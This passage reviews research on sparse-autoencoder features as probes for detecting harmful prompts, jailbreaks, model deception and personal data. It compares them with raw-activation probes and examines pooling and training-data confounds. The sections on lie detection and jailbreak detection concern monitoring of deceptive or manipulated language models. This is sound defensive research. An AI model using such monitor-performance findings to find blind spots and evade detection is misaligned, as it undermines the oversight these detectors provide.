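Chanin calculated the rank correlation between how well an SAE recovered the true directions and how accurate its 16-feature probes were.

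| Target of the probe | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Combination of concepts inside the dictionary | +0.87 |
| Combination of concepts inside and outside | +0.82 |
| Single concept outside | +0.19 |
| Combination of concepts outside | −0.22 |

A better SAE gives a better detector if it has learned at least part of the target concept, but not otherwise. If the dictionary lacks the concept, the detector's builder would probably gain more from a different dictionary than from a more accurate one of the same size.

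Which concepts a dictionary learns depends strongly on how common they are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harsher test, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, where random directions overlap almost three times as much as in 768. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. In the simpler of two settings, TopK recovered nearly all of the true features, but the other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained 67 to 73% of the variance. In the more variable setting, every design captured only the most frequent features. A builder therefore can't infer from a good reconstruction that the dictionary contains a rare category.

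Whether a dictionary contains a concept also depends partly on chance. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A category missing from one dictionary may be present in another, but choosing the best of several dictionaries uses labels.

In the artificial data, recall rises and precision falls as more features are allowed to fire on each example, and Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern for first letters in real SAEs. A probe can correct some of the extra firing by raising its threshold, since false activations are often weak, but it can't recover a positive example on which the feature's value is zero. This suggests that a less sparse dictionary is often the better choice for a detector, which agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAEs with a higher L0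 made better probes.

### Deception and jailbreaks

Detecting deception would be valuable, but reliable examples of it are hard to collect. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tried SAE probes for deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes did better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a more even result for Gemma 2 27B. Across several kinds of lie, SAE features scored the same as raw activations or slightly lower on most datasets and with most types of probe. The main exception was a setting that puts the model under harm-related pressure, where SAE features improved some scores and seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

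This near-equality suggests that the SAE kept most of the information about deception. But it does not show that a few features contain that information, and the comparison covers only one layer of one model.

The most negative results concern jailbreaks. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), Rahman compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features |
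|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman argues that SAEs discard directions that vary little overall but distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. In support, he reports that one of the main directions in a safety-related part of the activations accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% of the variance in what the reconstruction leaves out. The calculation for rare categories predicts this kind of loss.

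The size of the gaps is harder to believe. A score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, whereas Smith and colleagues used a handful of features to get a nearly perfect score on familiar prompts, in a task that also included jailbreaks. When Rahman gave a probe both the raw activations and the SAE features, it reached between 88% and 106% of the raw-activation probe's performance. A well-tuned probe could have given the features no weight, so a fall to 88% suggests that some of the gap comes from how he fitted the probes.

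Rahman also found that, for 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features had a safety-related description. He therefore recommends detecting jailbreaks with raw activations and using the features to explain why a prompt was flagged. The 98% figure shows that the dictionaries contain related concepts, but a detector needs features that stay inactive on harmless prompts about dangerous subjects. Repeating the count on such prompts would show whether these features do. The large gaps come from a single-author preprint and need replication before a builder relies on them.

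## Whether reported gains come from the features or from the pooling of tokens

The tests on harmful intent and jailbreaks went against dictionary features, but two well-known reports on applied detectors favoured them. Anthropic's report concerns prompts about bioweapons, and the one from Goodfire, an interpretability company, concerns personal data. In both reports, the SAE probe differed from the detectors it was compared with in more than its input. It may have pooled tokens in a way that suited it better, or used an SAE whose training text matched the task. Either difference could raise a detector's score even if the features did nothing to reduce the labels needed.

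### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues report on classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Bricken and colleagues studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had a dictionary of about a million features. They included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data. Their classifiers were logistic regressions on the model's middle layer, with an L1 penalty for features and an L2 penalty for raw activations. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic datasets and one written by people. For each prompt, they used either the values at the last token or the largest value of each feature or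 activation dimension across all tokens.

On the synthetic datasets, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the small model, and they did best on Sonnet. On the human-written prompts, however, last-token inputs beat max-pooled ones on the small model, and raw activations slightly beat features on Sonnet.

The largest gain for features came on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. With an SAE trained on text that was 90% biology, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. Bricken and colleagues take this as evidence that features may generalise better to unfamiliar formats.

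However, results on the synthetic datasets probably overstate how much the features help. Max-pooling and extra biology text both helped on synthetic prompts, but neither helped on the human-written ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may overfit, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They also found that the classifier treated a feature for certain formatting instructions as a sign of harmlessness. When they removed this feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed the same on the human-written one. Part of the synthetic score therefore came from an incidental pattern in how the prompts were written.

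Another result from Bricken and colleagues makes it harder to credit the features for the reported gains. They trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activations. They suggest that the L1 penalty in SAE training shrinks feature values, so some of each feature remains in the residual. If so, the residual classifier was partly using the same concepts, but without the dictionary separating them. They conclude that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when performance matters most.

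### Why max-pooling suits dictionary features

Kantamneni and colleagues object that Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations one dimension at a time. A single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, so its largest value over a text gives little information about any concept.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a token expresses the harmful concept when both are high. A dictionary feature for the concept adds the two numbers and replaces negative sums with zero.

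| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, token A | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Harmless text, token B | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Harmless text, max-pooled** | **3** | **3** | **0** |
| Harmful text, token A | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Harmful text, token B | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful text, token C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Harmful text, max-pooled** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

After max-pooling, the raw activations of the two texts are identical, so no classifier could use them to tell the texts apart, however many labels it was trained on. Pooling combines values from different tokens, which makes the harmless text look harmful. The feature avoids this because the SAE combines the dimensions within each token before pooling.

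A raw-activation probe can also use max-pooling, by computing a score $w \cdot x_t$ for each token $t$ and taking the highest. Kramár and colleagues use a version called MultiMax, which passes each activation through a small neural network, takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions, and adds up those scores. Max-pooling therefore works without a dictionary, as long as there is a direction along which to score tokens. An SAE supplies many such directions without labels, whereas a probe has to learn its own from labelled data.

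Taking the maximum isn't always the best choice. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that averaging works badly when only a few tokens matter, because if $R$ of $L$ tokens carry the signal, averaging shrinks the signal in proportion to $R/L$ but the noise only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. The table applies this to a text of 200 tokens, assuming that the right direction is known and that each token's score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

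| Where the concept appears | AUROC, average score | AUROC, highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 200 tokens, raising each score by $6\sigma$ | 0.73 | >0.999 |
| All 200 tokens, raising each score by $0.3\sigma$ | 0.999 | about 0.7 |

A dangerous request inside a long harmless message is like the case in the top row, while the language or general subject of a text is more like the bottom one. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports slightly better results for mean pooling than for max pooling of SAE features, possibly because its 35 tasks included identifying languages, programming languages and topics.

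### The attention-pooled probe

Bricken and colleagues suggested that learned pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues built such a probe for raw activations. Its score is

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}.$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, and the vector $q$ sets its weight $a_t$. The weights add up to 1. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe averages the scores. If $q$ is a large multiple of $v$, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token. The probe can therefore learn to behave like mean pooling or max-pooling of scores, depending on the task, but it has to learn twice as many weights as an ordinary linear probe.

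Long texts are difficult for this design. Suppose $q \cdot x_t$ is 6 higher for one relevant token than for all the others. In a text of 200 tokens, that token receives 67% of the weight, but in a text of 10,000 tokens it receives only 4%. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long texts, and they introduced MultiMax partly to stop long texts from diluting the signal.

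### The same datasets with different pooling

Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling to check whether Anthropic's positive result could come from a weak baseline. They compared raw-activation probes with probes on 128 SAE features.

- When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets.
- When the SAE probes used max-pooled features and the raw-activation probes still used the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6%.
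- When the raw-activation side could also use attention pooling, and validation scores chose between last-token and pooled versions for both methods, SAE probes won on 8.7%.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but their results table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of only five datasets. Adding another probe to the raw-activation options would also tend to reduce the SAE probes' wins, even if the new probe were no better on average.

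The AUROC scores are more informative than the wins. The averages below come from the 46 datasets in the table, using the SAE with an L0 of 408.

| Probe | Average of 46 datasets | Hate speech | Whether a person is a singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, last token | 0.934 | 0.722 | 0.959 |
| SAE features, last token | 0.919 | 0.674 | 0.946 |
| SAE features, max-pooled | 0.924 | 0.788 | 0.862 |
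| Raw activations, attention-pooled | 0.940 | 0.812 | 0.928 |

SAE features score about 0.015 lower than raw activations, whether both methods use the last token or the whole text. Pooling raises the average score by about 0.005 for each method. Features therefore seem to have given no average advantage in either setting, although results varied a great deal between datasets.

On hate speech, the features' advantage disappeared once the baseline also pooled tokens. Max-pooled features beat a last-token probe on raw activations by 0.066, but lost by 0.024 when the raw-activation probe used attention pooling to draw on the whole text. Pooling hurt both methods when the task was to detect whether a person is a singer, probably because the last token already held most of the relevant information.

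This is still an imperfect test of the features because the two pooled probes use different pooling methods. The table includes neither attention-pooled SAE features nor max-pooled raw activations. Adding both, along with a probe that takes the highest token score, would show more clearly how much of each gain depends on matching the pooling to the input.

The same question applies to the favourable results from Gallifant and colleagues, who gave their SAE probe every token but the raw-activation probe only the last one. *Attention probes* (2025), a blog post from the AI research organisation EleutherAI, reports that raw-activation probes on datasets from Gallifant and colleagues' code generally did better with activations averaged over all tokens than with the last token alone. The last-token baseline was therefore a weak choice for those tasks, and pooling could account for at least part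 of the reported gain.

EleutherAI found that attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat mean pooling, while probes with one set had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues used only one set, so their attention-pooled baseline may not have been the strongest.

Gallifant and colleagues also converted each feature to 0 or 1, which might have helped. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on their max-pooled features with the same threshold of 1, and performance got worse. But they used 128 features instead of the full set, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit in Gallifant and colleagues' setting. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

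Tillman and Mossing's result for max-pooled SAE features on GPT-4o has the same weakness, because their raw-activation probe used only the last token. In Smith and colleagues' test of harmful intent, the raw-activation probe was already nearly perfect, so better pooling would have added little.

### Goodfire's personal-data detector

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The detector labels each token separately, so max-pooling over a message can't explain its performance.

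The team generated synthetic examples in English and Japanese to avoid training on customers' personal data. They tested the detectors on synthetic data and on real messages to the agent. All the probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model. The team compared SAE probes, raw-activation probes, attention probes on both SAE features and raw activations, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

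The SAE probes had higher recall than the other probes, most clearly on real messages. They matched DeBERTa when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, but DeBERTa did better when covering half of them was enough. The SAE probe scored 96% F1, while prompting the same Llama model scored 51%. This shows the benefit of probing a small model instead of prompting it, but a raw-activation probe might have shown a similar benefit.

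The advantage over raw-activation probes is more relevant here, and it has at least two possible causes besides the features. The SAE may have benefited from its training text, which included Japanese as well as English, although Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese. On the training distribution, SAE probes did better in the Japanese and multilingual settings but not in English alone. The comparison between languages is rough, because the team used a different SAE and a different version of Llama for the Japanese tests.

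The choice of classifier may also have favoured the features. The main SAE probe was a random forest, and the main raw-activation probe used XGBoost, which builds boosted decision trees. Both compare one input number at a time with a threshold. Like max-pooling, this suits features better than raw dimensions because individual features can have a meaning. Bricken and colleagues found that simple decision trees did better with features than with raw activations, but that logistic regression beat the trees. The Rakuten team also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each input, which partly answers the concern. But the classifier that does best on synthetic examples may not transfer best to real messages.

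Goodfire suggests that its result may differ from earlier ones because the shift from synthetic to real data was larger, and because its SAE had only 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions, which may have reduced feature splitting. The SAE probes also generally had an advantage when the team changed some training labels to the wrong type of personal data. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage, but they used logistic regression rather than random forests.

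Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. Its *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* presents the same project as a success for Ember, the company's interpretability platform, and reports cost savings of 15 to 500 times over prompted language models with comparable performance. The research post gives 10 to 500 times. It also reports results less helpful to the company, including DeBERTa's. Still, outside researchers would need access to private customer messages to repeat the most important test.

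### Separating the sources of gain

To find out where a gain comes from, a researcher has to change one part of the detector and keep the others fixed.

| Possible source | Comparison that isolates it | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Features | SAE features against raw activations, with the same tokens and classifier | With last-token inputs in Kantamneni and colleagues' test, features score 0.015 lower on average |
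| Pooling | Last token against the whole text, with the same kind of input | In the same test, pooling adds about 0.005 on average, and 0.09 to 0.11 on hate speech |
| SAE training text | A general SAE against a domain-specific one, with the same pooling | Bricken and colleagues' extra biology text helped on all datasets except the human-written one |

Anthropic's scores of 0.96 against 0.90 don't isolate the effect of the features, because the SAE had been trained on a large amount of biology text and the raw-activation classifier had not. Pooling over the message can't explain the Rakuten result, but the SAE's Japanese training text or the choice of classifier still could.

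Domain-specific training could still save labels, because a builder can collect biology text without deciding which passages are harmful. Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap to their raw-activation probe by fine-tuning SAEs on conversations. However, the extra biology text in Anthropic's experiment was synthetic, so the SAE may have learned features that suited the style of the synthetic test prompts. That would explain why the extra text didn't help on human-written prompts.

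A fair baseline would be a raw-activation probe with a covariance correction estimated from the same unlabelled text used to train the domain-specific SAE. If the SAE features still did better, that would suggest that more of the gain comes from the dictionary.

### Whether any of these studies varied the number of labels

Bricken and colleagues describe no experiment that varies the number of training prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues varied it for last-token probes but not for pooled ones. Goodfire mentions a test of dataset size, but the results in its appendix cover only distribution shift, language and wrong labels. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether pooled features would reduce the number of labels a detector needs.

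The results could differ in either direction with only a few labels. An attention-pooled probe has to learn which tokens matter and how to score them. With ten examples, it could easily give most of its weight to the wrong tokens. An SAE already has a direction for every feature, so a builder can max-pool the features without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues' pooled comparison may therefore understate the value of features when labels are scarce.

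Max-pooling makes it harder to choose the right feature than using only the last token, because irrelevant features have more chances to fire. Suppose each of 131,072 irrelevant features fires independently on 0.1% of tokens. In a 200-token text, each has an 18% chance of firing at least once. With four positives and four negatives, about 64 of these features would fire on every positive and no negative by chance. With last-token inputs, the expected number is close to zero. With eight examples of each kind, the expected number under max-pooling falls to about 0.03. Real features often fire on several neighbouring tokens, so the problem is probably smaller, but max-pooling can still require some of the labels that a dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

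Averaging before encoding would reduce the number of active features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, train an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, so each turn has one short list of active features. In their preliminary tests, a language model preferred these features for describing a turn 77% of the time. But with these features it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% with ordinary features. That loss of detail might matter for a detector that must find a dangerous sentence in a long message, but the researchers did not test detection.

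Tyagi and Heimersheim's design comes closer to separating the effect of the features from that of pooling. Using as few as one positive example, they trained linear and SAE probes with the same four kinds of pooling (mean, max, last token and a softmax-weighted sum), and also tested attention probes. The gains from extra negatives described earlier are averages over the five best probes, so they don't separate the two effects. Comparing SAE and linear probes that use the same pooling, at each number of positives, would separate them for spam and dishonest answers.
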